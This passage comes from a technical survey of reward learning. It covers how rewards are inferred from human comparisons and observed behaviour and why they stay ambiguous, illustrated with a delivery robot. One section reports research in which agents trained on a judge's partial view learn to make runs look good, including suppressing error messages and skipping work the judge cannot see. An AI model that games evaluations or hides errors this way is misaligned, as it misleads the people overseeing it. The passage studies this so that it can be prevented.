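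An agent with the right kind of noise reveals more about its reward, because the investigator can infer the gaps in value between actions from how often it takes each one. Skalse and colleagues show that two kinds of change to the reward still leave the agent's policy the same: potential shaping and what they call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such results to continuous states and actions.

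Redistribution can hide the difference between success and failure. Suppose the gripper slips on the last step in half of all runs, whatever the robot does, and the run then ends. A reward of 3 for a delivery and 0 for a drop averages 1.5, as does a reward of 0 for a delivery and 3 for a drop, so the robot would behave identically under both. A judge who ranks run A above run C rules out the second reward.

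All of these results also assume that the investigator knows how the agent turns its reward into actions. If the investigator doesn't know this, the reward is even more ambiguous.

### When the ambiguity matters

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the investigator wants a good policy for the same environment. The table lists Skalse and colleagues' results for unlimited data. It leaves out changes to the reward for steps that are impossible or that the agent could never reach, because these changes do not affect behaviour in that environment.

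| Data | Undetected changes | Enough to find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry frequencies, fragments | None | Yes |
| Bradley-Terry frequencies, whole runs | Shaping with equal Φ at every start | Yes |
| Noise-free order, fragments or whole runs | At least scaling, sometimes much more | Not always |
| Noise-free choices between gambles | Scaling, and shaping with equal Φ at every start | Yes |
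| Policy of an agent with the assumed noise | Any shaping, and redistribution | Yes |
| Policy of an optimal agent | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |

The last row shows that an investigator needs to know only a little about a reward to act well in a familiar place. When outcomes are uncertain, even noise-free comparisons can fail to provide that much information, as in the choice between the robot's two routes.

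Moving the reward to a new environment is riskier. If an engineer repairs the gripper so that it never slips, a successful delivery earns nothing under the reward that gives 3 for a drop, and a robot trained on that reward would have no incentive to deliver parcels. Skalse and colleagues prove that the transfer can go arbitrarily wrong, because redistribution can give an action any expected reward wherever its outcome probabilities differ in the new environment. This result applies to rewards inferred from behaviour, provided that the reward can depend on an action's outcome.

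Bradley-Terry comparisons avoid that problem because the judge evaluates each outcome separately. But they provide no information about the reward in states that the agent could not reach before. If the robot moves to a building with stairs, no comparison from the hallway constrains the reward for falling down the stairs.

Some differences also matter when the investigator reads the reward as a statement of goals. The sign of the weight on steps is one of them. In a hallway where the robot can produce only runs A to D, and can choose freely among them, both sets of weights lead it to choose A, but one describes a manager who wants parcels quickly and the other a manager who would rather wait. Whether the manager rewards deliveries or punishes drops may only be a difference in how the reward is written, because potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment with the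 same discount factor.

### Acting on a whole set of rewards

Most methods deal with the ambiguity by picking one reward that fits and treating it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep the whole set of rewards that fit, which they call the feasible set. Each comparison or demonstration rules out some rewards, and the feasible set contains those that survive them all. The investigator then specifies what the reward is for, and a loss that measures how badly a decision x would turn out if r were the true reward. The method chooses the decision with the smallest worst-case loss:

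choose x to minimise the maximum of L(r, x) over all r in the feasible set

The loss that remains in the worst case measures how little the data reveal about the task at hand. If it is too large, the investigator knows to collect more data before acting. (An investigator who can assign probabilities to the rewards could use a posterior distribution instead of the worst case.)

Suppose the investigator wants to know how much the manager would prefer run A to a 20-step delivery that leaves the vase intact. The runs differ by ten steps, so the answer is −w₂, which is 1 under the manager's weights. If every weight is assumed to lie between −3 and 3, the ranking A, B, C, D is consistent with any answer in that range, so it adds nothing to the initial assumption for this question. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 0, which could be off by as much as 3. If the manager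 also ranks the 20-step delivery below A, the range shrinks to between 0 and 3, the estimate becomes 1.5, and the worst-case error falls to 1.5.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates the difference in expected return between two policies when more than one reward fits the data. The data can include noise-free comparisons of runs or policies, and demonstrations that fall short of optimal by no more than a known amount. Rob-ReL finds the largest difference, M, and the smallest, m, among the rewards that fit. Its estimate is (M + m)/2, with a worst-case error of (M − m)/2.

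The algorithm estimates the policies and some of the transition probabilities from a finite number of runs, so its guarantee allows for an extra error ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate's error is at most the true worst-case value plus ε, and the reported worst-case error is within ε of its true value. The number of runs needed grows as 1/ε² and polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and the length of a run. The proof assumes that at least one reward satisfies every constraint with some margin, and a smaller margin requires more runs.

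In a small demonstration, the researchers invented a person called Alice, who values three kinds of object on a road. They asked how much she would prefer a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. The true difference was 0.39. From six demonstrations and comparisons, Rob-ReL calculated that the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so it estimated 0.2 with a worst-case error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have led to an error of 1.64. Because the range includes both positive and negative values, the data did not determine which policy Alice preferred, and a method that returned a single reward would not have shown this.

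The guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the feasible set. A single mistaken comparison can exclude it, as can an overconfident claim about how close a demonstrator came to optimal behaviour. The actual error could then be larger than the calculated worst case.

The same approach can also choose a single reward, the one whose greatest distance from any reward in the feasible set is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli point out that this reward may lie outside the set. The safest single choice can therefore be a reward that the data have already ruled out as a description of what the judge wants.

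## What a judge compares when shown part of a run

Christiano and colleagues showed people clips lasting one or two seconds, which often end before the consequences of the agent's actions appear. Their method assumes that a judge compares only the rewards inside each clip. Two clips of the delivery robot give reason to doubt this. Clip 1 shows the first nine steps of run A and ends with the robot outside the right door, still holding the parcel. In clip 2, the robot stands still at the start of the hallway for four steps. The manager's reward deducts 0.1 for each step, so the rewards total −0.9 in clip 1 and −0.4 in clip 2, and a manager who compared only those totals would favour standing still.

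### Three scores for a clip

A choice model for clips needs a score for each clip and a rule that turns two scores into a choice. The rule can still be a logistic function of the difference between the scores, but researchers disagree about how to score a clip.

*Partial return* is the sum of the rewards inside the clip, and most research on learning from human preferences uses it.

*Bootstrapped return* adds the judge's estimate of what will follow:

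bootstrapped return = sum of rewards in the clip + V(last state)

V(s) is the total reward that the judge expects from state s onwards. From outside the door, the robot earns 3 − 0.1 = 2.9 by taking one more step. From the start of the hallway, it can earn at most 2.0, as in run A.

*Regret* measures how far the robot's actions fell short of the best available ones:

regret = Σ [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

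V\*(s) is the highest expected return available from state s. Q\*(s, a) is the expected return if the robot takes action a there and acts optimally afterwards. An optimal action has a regret of zero, and a judge who follows this model tends to choose the clip with less regret. Every step in clip 1 is optimal, while each step of standing still has a regret of 0.1.

| Score | Clip 1 (nearly delivers) | Clip 2 (stands still) | Likely choice |
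|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −0.9 | −0.4 | Clip 2, 62% of the time |
| Bootstrapped return | −0.9 + 2.9 = 2.0 | −0.4 + 2.0 = 1.6 | Clip 1, 60% of the time |
| Regret | 0 | 0.4 | Clip 1, 60% of the time |

Making the clips equally long would not fix the problem with partial return. Nine steps of standing still also score −0.9, so a judge going by partial return would have no preference between a robot that had nearly finished and one that had not started.

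Bootstrapped return and regret agree about these clips because both clips begin in the same place, the outcome of every action is certain, and the manager knows the hallway. Regret is then the best return available at the start, which is the same for both clips, minus the bootstrapped return. If the clips begin in different places, the two models can disagree. A clip of only the last step of run A, when the parcel arrives, has a bootstrapped return of 2.9, compared with 2.0 for clip 1. Both have a regret of zero because the robot made no mistake in either.

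The models also disagree when chance affects the outcome. If the gripper slips half the time on the last step, whatever the robot does, a clip of a dropped parcel and a clip of a delivery both have zero regret. A judge who follows regret would call them equally good, but a judge who follows either of the other models would much prefer the delivery. Since the label "failed run" depends on the outcome, it can contradict regret-based comparisons of the same runs.

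### Mistaking a good position for a reward

An investigator who assumes the wrong score will misread the judge's choices. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) analyse the case where the judge follows bootstrapped return but the investigator assumes partial return. In their proof, the judge compares single steps from the same state, with enough pairs to link all the states. The learned reward then equals V plus a constant, so the investigator mistakes how promising each state is for how rewarding it is to be there.

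For the delivery robot, V is 2.9 outside the door and 3 once the parcel has arrived. If the constant is zero, a robot trained on these numbers earns 2.9 for every step it waits outside the door, but only a single 3 for delivering, which ends the run. It would do best to wait for as long as it could. (A constant of −3 would happen to remove this incentive, but the comparisons do not determine the constant.)

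In some environments, even a slight confusion of this kind leads to the worst possible behaviour. Marklund and colleagues give an example with three states. The first state gives no reward, and the agent rarely leaves it, say on one step in a hundred. It then reaches a middle state with a reward of −1, and from there it can move on to a goal with a reward of 20 before returning to the first state. The best policy always moves on from the middle state and averages about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward gives the middle state +1 instead of −1, staying there seems to average 1 per step, against about 0.21 for moving on. The agent therefore stays, and its true average is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

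They see the same pattern in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent had to use a ladder to reach a key but stayed at the top rung indefinitely. The cause is less certain there because the judge in most of those experiments was a program that read the true score, so the learned reward may not have come from a judge thinking ahead.

### Which comparisons would reveal the reward

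In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox and colleagues proposed the regret model and asked which rule an investigator would want a judge to follow. They call a choice model identifiable if unlimited comparisons of all clips of a given length lead to a reward with the same optimal policies as the judge's reward.

Partial return can fail this test because a noise-free ranking of outcomes does not show which risks are worth taking, as with the robot's two routes. In one counterexample, an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with even odds of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10, but a judge who follows partial return gives the same ranking whether it is 9 or 11. A judge who follows regret would rank both outcomes of the gamble above the safe action if the prize were 11 and below it if the prize were 9.

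Noise in the judge's answers would make it possible to tell the two prizes apart under partial return, but comparing clips of equal length would still not reveal a constant added to every step's reward. If each clip is only one step long, the comparisons also give no information about how heavily the judge discounts later rewards.

Regret succeeds because optimal clips have zero regret and all other clips have more, so the clips at the top of the judge's order are exactly the optimal ones. These clips show which actions are optimal in each state, and any reward that reproduces the judge's choices must make the same actions optimal. This holds even if the judge's choices are noisy, as long as the judge chooses the clip with less regret more than half the time.

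The proof assumes that the judge can recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues compare this to the assumption in imitation learning that people can give nearly optimal demonstrations. The proof therefore requires the judge to have the competence that ranked data were supposed to make unnecessary. The investigator also has to work out the best possible behaviour under each candidate reward, which takes much more computation than adding up rewards.

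### Which rule people follow

Knox and colleagues tested the models on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, who first learned a delivery game. In the game, a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid and pays $1 or $2 for most moves, depending on the road surface. It earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the game or seemed inattentive, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

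The average loss on held-out preferences was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. Regret therefore gave a typical answer a probability of about 57 per cent, and partial return gave it about 54 per cent. Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual answers well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip that did more to improve the van's position.

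The researchers also learned rewards from these preferences. Both models always led to near-optimal driving with large data sets, but the regret model did so more often with small ones. After the first round of data collection, partial return had produced worse driving than random moves, so the researchers collected a second round solely to improve its results, which gave partial return an advantage in the comparison.

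Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used similar games to test whether an investigator could change the rule people follow. Some participants saw each clip's partial return or regret on screen. Others learned to calculate one of these scores. Both methods moved people's choices significantly towards the intended model.

Changing the wording of the question had a smaller effect. Nine people who were asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" gave answers significantly closer to partial return than nine who were asked which path they preferred. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" did not bring answers significantly closer to regret, possibly because they were already close to it. When the researchers taught people in one game and tested them in another, regret fitted the answers of untrained people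 better than partial return fitted the answers of people trained in it.

Getting people to follow the assumed rule did not always produce a better reward. People who had learned to calculate partial return followed it closely, but the reward learned from their answers led to worse driving than the reward learned from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return's identifiability problems.

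In most of these games, the outcome of every move was certain, so a good decision always led to a good position. The researchers therefore added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. With ten people in each group, the question about better decision-making again did not move choices significantly towards regret. A new question asked which path people would "prefer to start with". It was meant to draw attention to where the van ended up, but it moved choices significantly towards regret instead. It is still unclear whether people judge the decision or its result when luck is involved.

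### Judges with false beliefs

All of these participants had learned how their game worked, but a real judge may be wrong about the environment. For example, the manager might believe that a door in an alcove two steps from the robot's starting point leads straight to the recipient, when there is actually a brick wall behind it. A clip in which the robot enters the alcove has a partial return of −0.2. The manager expects a delivery on the next step, worth 2.9, so the clip's bootstrapped return is 2.7, and the manager prefers it to clip 1. An investigator who knows about the wall, and assumes that the manager does too, would conclude that the manager wants the robot in the alcove.

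Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposed avoiding this mistake by fitting a reward r and an estimate V at the same time, and allowing V to be wrong. The data can separate the two because V depends only on where a clip ends. For example, the manager could compare two clips that both end in the alcove, one of which includes five extra steps of waiting there. V is the same for both clips, so a preference for the shorter one shows that the manager sees no value in time spent in the alcove, and that its appeal must come from V.

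They prove that this works for a wide class of judges, under two assumptions about runs that continue forever. The first is that some reward function represents the judge's preferences between possible futures, including uncertain ones. The second is that the judge prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it, and that they imagine every future unfolding by the same rules, even if those rules are wrong. Some pair of r and V then reproduces the judge's choices between clips, and in every such pair r correctly represents the judge's preferences between futures.

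The judge must also believe that the effects of a clip eventually fade. This excludes a manager who thinks an intact vase would stand forever and a broken one would never be replaced. Marklund and Van Roy show that adding imaginary states can extend the result to some judges who break these rules, including those who judge by partial return.

A test of the idea used two simulated judges who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One judge knew that the walls were solid, while the other believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, which made every corner seem close to the goal. The judges therefore chose differently between short, random clips, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where the goal is worth 1 and every other square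 is worth 0.

That is a lot of comparisons for 25 squares. Learning was slower still when the judge's estimates of the future were larger, because they outweighed the rewards inside the clips. Using only pairs of clips that ended on the same square made learning faster. The judges were programs that followed the bootstrapped model exactly, so the experiment shows that the inference works but not that people choose this way.

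Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when the investigator assumes the wrong model. The table shows whether unlimited comparisons would lead to a reward that matches the judge's goals. In the two rows on regret, the investigator knows how the environment really works.

| Judge follows | Investigator assumes partial return | Investigator assumes regret | Investigator assumes bootstrapped return |
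|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | Not always | Not always | Not always |
| Bootstrapped return, whatever the beliefs | Not always | Not always | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption, but it does not help with a judge who follows regret and has false beliefs. The human studies do not show how common such judges are. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments, paired clips began in the same state, so in the games without tunnels a person who followed bootstrapped return with correct beliefs would have given the same answers as one who followed regret. They left the bootstrapped model to future work. Researchers could teach people a false map, then test whether their choices between clips with the same ending still reflected the true rewards.

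It is also unclear whose behaviour the judge imagines after the clip ends. Regret assumes that the judge compares each action with the best possible one. *SP3O* (2026) makes a weaker assumption, that the judge can work out from the clips how events unfold under the policy being judged. Under this assumption, standing outside the door is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.5 for a robot that drops four parcels in five, compared with 2.9 for a reliable robot.

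### Judges who miss part of the run

A judge may also have to guess what happened during a run. Lang and colleagues study judges who see only some of the evidence, such as a log file. These judges form a belief about what probably happened and compare the returns they expect under it. An investigator who assumes the judge saw the whole run learns how good each run looks to the judge, and an agent trained on the result learns to make its runs look good.

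Suppose the manager can see when the parcel arrives but cannot see the vase. After a six-step delivery, the manager thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the robot broke the vase. Run B then appears to be worth 2.4 − 0.2 = 2.2, although its true return is 1.4. The manager is sure that a ten-step delivery left the vase intact, so run A appears to be worth its true return of 2.0. A robot trained on these apparent returns would break the vase every time. To prevent this, the manager would have to put the chance of a broken vase above 40 per cent.

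Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows it if its apparent return is higher, and the judge overestimates its runs by more on average, than for a truly optimal policy. Here the apparent return rises from 2.0 to 2.2, and the average overestimate rises from 0 to 0.8. The definition does not require the robot to intend to deceive anyone.

A suspicious judge causes a different problem. If the manager thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the vase is broken after run A and a 90 per cent chance after run B, both runs appear to be worth 1.5. The robot could follow run A's route and spend three extra steps photographing the intact vase, which would make its true and apparent returns both 1.7. Training would therefore teach it to take the photograph, although run A without the photograph is actually worth 2.0. This is *overjustification*, in which the judge underestimates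 the robot less on average but the robot's true return falls.

Lang and colleagues consider the case where what happened fully determines what the judge sees. They prove that if a policy trained on apparent returns is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look best, the trained policy must show at least one of these two faults.

One of the paper's simulations produced both faults. An agent could install a software package with a log that showed nothing on success, install it with a long log that the judge disliked, or skip the installation. When the judge assumed that an empty log had a 90 per cent chance of meaning success, the agent learned to skip the installation, and the judge overestimated its runs by 4.5 on average. When the judge assumed a 10 per cent chance, the agent learned to produce the long log. The first option was the best choice in both cases.

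Building the judge's beliefs into the choice model fixed both problems. But in another simulation, the agent still learned to hide error messages. A successful installation looked the same to the judge whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so the comparisons revealed only an average of the returns with and without suppression.

The manager's view of six-step deliveries has the same limitation. The manager values such a delivery at 2.4 with the vase intact and 1.4 with it broken, which average 2.2 under the manager's belief. Someone with the same belief who valued both outcomes at 2.2 would give the same answers. Even an investigator who knew the belief exactly could not tell these two people apart with more comparisons of the same kind, but could by showing them the vase in a few runs.

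## Inferring a reward without assuming rationality

An investigator who knows what the manager believes about the vase can correct for that belief. Inferring both beliefs and reward from the manager's answers is harder, because different combinations of the two can produce the same answers. An agent's behaviour has the same ambiguity. A robot that drops most of its parcels might be trying to deliver them and failing, or it might be dropping them on purpose.

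In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (preprint 2017, NeurIPS 2018), Armstrong and Mindermann worked out how far this ambiguity goes. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's mistakes and biases. The investigator sees only the policy, p(R). A planner and reward function are *compatible* with the agent's behaviour if they produce exactly that policy.

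Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given the right planner. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy.

The table shows three explanations of a robot that always produces run A.

| Planner | Reward weights | Returns of A, B, C, D | Run produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest return | (3, −1, −1) | 2.0, 1.4, −1.0, −1.4 | A |
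| Picks the lowest return | (−3, 1, 1) | −2.0, −1.4, 1.0, 1.4 | A |
| Produces A out of habit | (0, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | A |

An engineer who wanted to help this robot maximize its reward would have no safe way to do so. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that any policy would do badly under some compatible reward. Its shortfall under that reward would be at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could have under any reward.

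### Why more environments do not help

Observing an agent in more environments resolves some of the ambiguity in ordinary IRL. If the investigator knows that the agent is optimal, watching it in every possible environment determines its reward except for harmless differences, such as scale.

But a perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R cannot be told apart in any environment. For example, in a second hallway where going around the vase takes 20 extra steps, the manager's weights subtract 2 for the detour and 1 for a broken vase, so the maximiser drives through the vase. Under the reversed weights, driving through the vase gives the lower return, so the minimiser does the same.

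Observing the robot in a different building could rule out a habit of repeating the movements of run A, since it would hit a wall, but not a habit that specifies what to do in every building. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the investigator already knows the agent's whole policy, so there is nothing left to observe.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Their argument has five steps:

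1. Take the simplest planner and reward that are compatible with the behaviour. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to output the policy.
2. A few more lines turn the policy into a degenerate explanation. One option is a planner that always returns this policy, together with a reward of zero. Another is a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, together with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward.
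3. The degenerate explanations are therefore longer than the simplest one by at most a small constant, c, which is the length of the added code.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little code, so any explanation has a reversed twin of about the same length.
5. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably much longer than any of these, because it has to separate the agent's goals from its mistakes.

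The first four steps amount to a proof if the programming language can express these operations briefly. The fifth step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by citing an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation would have to specify how much of each price was bias. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

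The conjecture matters because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of length. If the reasonable explanation were the shortest after all, a degenerate one 20 bits longer would be about a million times less probable. The reversed twin is harder to dismiss, at least for a perfect planner, because a program that minimises reward need not be longer than one that maximises it.

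Other measures of simplicity do not work either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time as well as program length still leaves degenerate explanations among the simplest. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because some degenerate explanations have a trivial planner and others have a trivial reward.

The investigator therefore has to make an assumption about the reward or the planner that cannot be learned from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*. People often agree in their judgements of what others want and what mistakes they make. Since the theorem applies to people too, those who agree must already share some assumptions of this kind.

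### Do comparisons avoid the problem?

When a judge ranks the robot's runs, the investigator doesn't need to model the robot. But the judge's answers are also behaviour, and a choice model links them to the judge's reward just as a planner links an agent's actions to its reward.

The impossibility result therefore applies to judges. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a manager with weights (3, −1, −1) prefers A to B 65 per cent of the time. A manager with weights (−3, 1, 1) who tends to choose the run with the lower return would answer every question with the same probabilities. So would a manager who cared about nothing and had memorised how often to give each answer. Checking whether the log-odds add up would not distinguish the three managers, because their answers are equally consistent.

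Such a reversal could easily happen by accident. If the manager thinks the question is which run to discard, every answer is reversed, and the investigator learns the weights (−3, 1, 1). A robot trained on them would leave parcels undelivered and break vases. The investigator would notice the error only if they already believed something about the manager's reward, for example that managers of delivery robots want parcels delivered.

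Comparisons let the investigator assume less. To infer a reward from the robot's behaviour, the investigator needs to know how well the robot grips, what it knows about the building, how far ahead it plans and how often it acts at random. To infer the order of the runs from a judge's answers, the investigator only needs to assume that the judge prefers the run with the higher return more than half the time. A judge can do this without being able to carry a parcel or plan a route.

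Inferring a reward from rankings still requires assumptions about the judge, who must favor the run with the higher return and apply one stable reward to every pair. The judge's answers must also depend on the returns of the runs shown, which fails if the judge has false beliefs about what happened or what comes next. To learn how much better one run is than another, the investigator usually also needs to know the form of the judge's errors. Ranking runs by when a learning agent produced them, as Brown and colleagues tried with T-REX, brings back an assumption about the agent, that it was improving over time.

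Using comparisons thus means assuming that the judge is rational instead of the agent. This helps an investigator who wants to infer the judge's reward, because judges are easier to check, for example by including a few pairs with known answers, such as a clean delivery and a dropped parcel. The impossibility result still fully applies to inferring the robot's goal, unless there is independent evidence that the robot and the judge have the same goal.

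### Modelling a known bias

One way to supply the missing assumption is to specify how the agent plans, including its biases. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied how much this helps. An optimal agent chooses the action with the highest average sum of immediate reward and the value of the next state. The paper changes one part of this calculation at a time to create eight types of bias, including random errors, optimism, overestimating one's control over events, and several kinds of short-sightedness.

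They simulated agents with each bias in 20 small random environments and inferred their rewards with a correct model of the bias. Seven of the eight biases, at the right strength and with enough data, led to better inferences than optimal behaviour did. The exception made agents react differently to gains and losses. The researchers had expected the optimal agent's reward to be the easiest to infer.

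The delivery robot shows how mistakes can be informative. An optimal robot that can produce either A or B will always choose A if the penalty for a broken vase is above 0.4, so its behaviour is the same for a penalty of 0.5 as for a penalty of 5. A robot with maximum-entropy noise would choose A about 52 per cent of the time in the first case and 99 per cent in the second. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments, noisy behaviour reveals exactly which of many rewards the agent has, even though optimal behaviour would be the same for all of them.

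The same pattern appeared in a driving simulator with four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the reward, so the inference was hardly better than a guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would drive off the road to overtake if the reward put enough weight on speed. Watching this driver removed about half the uncertainty about the reward.

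The benefit depends on having a good model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues treated biased agents as merely noisy, the inferred reward was sometimes worse than their estimate before seeing any behaviour. In one grid, a short-sighted agent went to a small reward nearby because it could not see a larger one further away. Treating the agent as noisy led to the false inference that the distant reward could not be much larger. Knowing the type of bias, but not its exact strength, was often enough to infer the reward more accurately than by treating the agent as noisy.

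All of these agents were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that real people have a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered, and that experimenters cannot directly observe a person's true reward. An experimenter who inferred that reward using a wrong theory of people's biases could mistake the result for confirmation of the theory.

### Learning the planner from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of specifying it. They assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar environments. This assumption still allows the reversed explanation, so they needed another and tried two.

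In one version, the investigator knows the agent's reward in some tasks. A neural network learns to predict the agent's policy from the map and the reward. The investigator then freezes the network and, for each new task, adjusts the reward until the network predicts the agent's behaviour.

In the other version, the investigator knows none of the rewards but assumes the agent is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal planner. Training then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the agent's behaviour.

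Shah and colleagues tested both versions on simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids. One agent was optimal and five had biases, including short-sightedness, overconfidence and giving too much weight to the near future. Each also had a noisy counterpart. The table shows the percentage of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner would earn by following the inferred reward, averaged over the six agents in each group.

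| Model of the agent | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to plan with noise | 75% | 85% |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts as optimal and then adjusts | 87% | 86% |
| The same network without the optimal start | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planning algorithm that assumes optimality | 96% | 48% |

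Learning the planner gave the best results overall, mainly because it handled both noisy and noise-free agents. For noise-free agents, it did no better than assuming they were optimal. The clearest evidence that it had learned a bias came from noisy agents that gave too much weight to the near future. With known rewards, it scored almost 99 per cent on these agents, compared with about 76 per cent for the network that allowed only for noise.

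Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning an agent's biases was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. Their results support this for agents without noise, where the exact planner did best even though it ignored the biases. But for noisy agents, the exact planner's false assumption did far more damage than the network's inaccuracy.

The network without the optimal start illustrates the impossibility result in practice. In new mazes with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72 per cent of the optimal agent's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the network that started as optimal. Yet its inferred reward was almost useless, so choosing between the two networks by their predictions would have meant choosing the wrong one.

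### Learning the reward directly

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) also learns from behaviour with known rewards but does not build a planner. One neural network summarises a set of runs from a task, and another uses that summary to predict the reward of a given state. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions. The central assumption is that new runs will come from the same distribution as the training runs, so the agent can make any kind of mistake as long as it makes the same kinds in both.

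Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the method's prediction approaches the average of all the rewards that could have led to the observed behaviour, weighted by their probability. For example, if half of the training robots that produced run A had a vase penalty of 1 and the other half had a penalty of 5, the method would infer a penalty of 3. Expected return is linear in the reward, so the policy that is best for this average reward also has the highest expected return averaged over the possible rewards. The proof assumes that the networks can represent the right answer, that training finds it, and that the labelled states cover the whole environment.

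The experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a goal, or pick up an object and place it there. In one set of training runs, the arm systematically reached for a point displaced from the goal, in the most extreme case the goal's mirror image. This resembles the manager who answers every question backwards, and known rewards solve the problem because they show how the behaviour relates to the goal. The method inferred good rewards as long as each wrong point corresponded to a single goal.

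The method could also learn from gestures. In the gestures for the pick-and-place task, the arm reached towards the goal without picking anything up. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means reaching the goal, agents trained on the inferred rewards averaged 0.82, compared with 0.90 for agents trained on the true reward. Three methods that imitated the gestures scored 0 or less. On the grids from Shah and colleagues' experiments, the method matched or beat their version with known rewards for every agent.

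These results required a lot of labelled data. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 runs and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. In a harder test, where the arm circled a wrong position, cutting the data to 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task reduced the pick-and-place score from 0.78 to 0.02. When the labelled states left gaps, the inferred reward sometimes had flaws that the new agent exploited.

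The known rewards came from a simulator. With people, the investigator would need another way to learn what they wanted, which leads back to the problem that Chan and colleagues describe. With trained systems, engineers know which reward they used in training, but that reward may not be the system's objective. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin but learned to run to the right. Labelling its runs "wants the coin" would teach the method to mistake the training reward for the objective in other systems too.

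### Agents that are still learning

Two papers from May 2026 replace a detailed model of the agent with a weaker claim about its competence. Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculate how well an observer does by copying the latest action of an improving agent. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 more than the limit on the agent's total shortfall. In tasks with several states, the observer copies the agent's latest action in each state, and the extra shortfall is at most the number of states.

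To prove that the observer cannot recover the reward itself, they use an agent that happens to choose the best action at the start and never tries another. That action could be worth 1 and the others 0, or all of them could be equally good. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, so whatever the observer predicts, the prediction will be wrong by a fixed amount at every step in at least one of them.

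The observer can do better if the agent chooses actions by applying the exponential noise rule, with a known amount of noise, to an estimate of the reward that improves over time. The observer then counts how often the agent has taken each action and calculates which reward would produce those frequencies. Mistakes caused by the agent's early ignorance make up a smaller share of the counts as the agent takes more actions.

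If the agent's total error about the reward grows no faster than √T over T steps, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, and the observer's average error per step shrinks to zero. The guarantee weakens if the agent rarely takes some of the actions. The paper includes no experiments, and it acknowledges that the noise rule poorly describes an agent with limited reasoning, since following the rule perfectly requires knowing every action's exact value.

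### Limits on how bad the agent is

Kim and colleagues' method takes recordings from several imperfect demonstrators and an upper limit on how far each one's expected return falls short of the best possible. It keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit, and it does not use a noise formula.

Suppose a robot always produces run B, and the investigator knows that its shortfall is at most 0.6. If the weights on delivery and steps are 3 and −1, the penalty for a broken vase can be at most 1, because otherwise run A would be more than 0.6 better than B. The limit also rules out the reversed weights (−3, 1, 1), because B would then fall 2.8 short of the best run, D, which would have a return of 1.4. The limit is therefore a normative assumption, stated as a number. Each additional demonstrator can rule out more rewards but can't restore any that were already ruled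 out.

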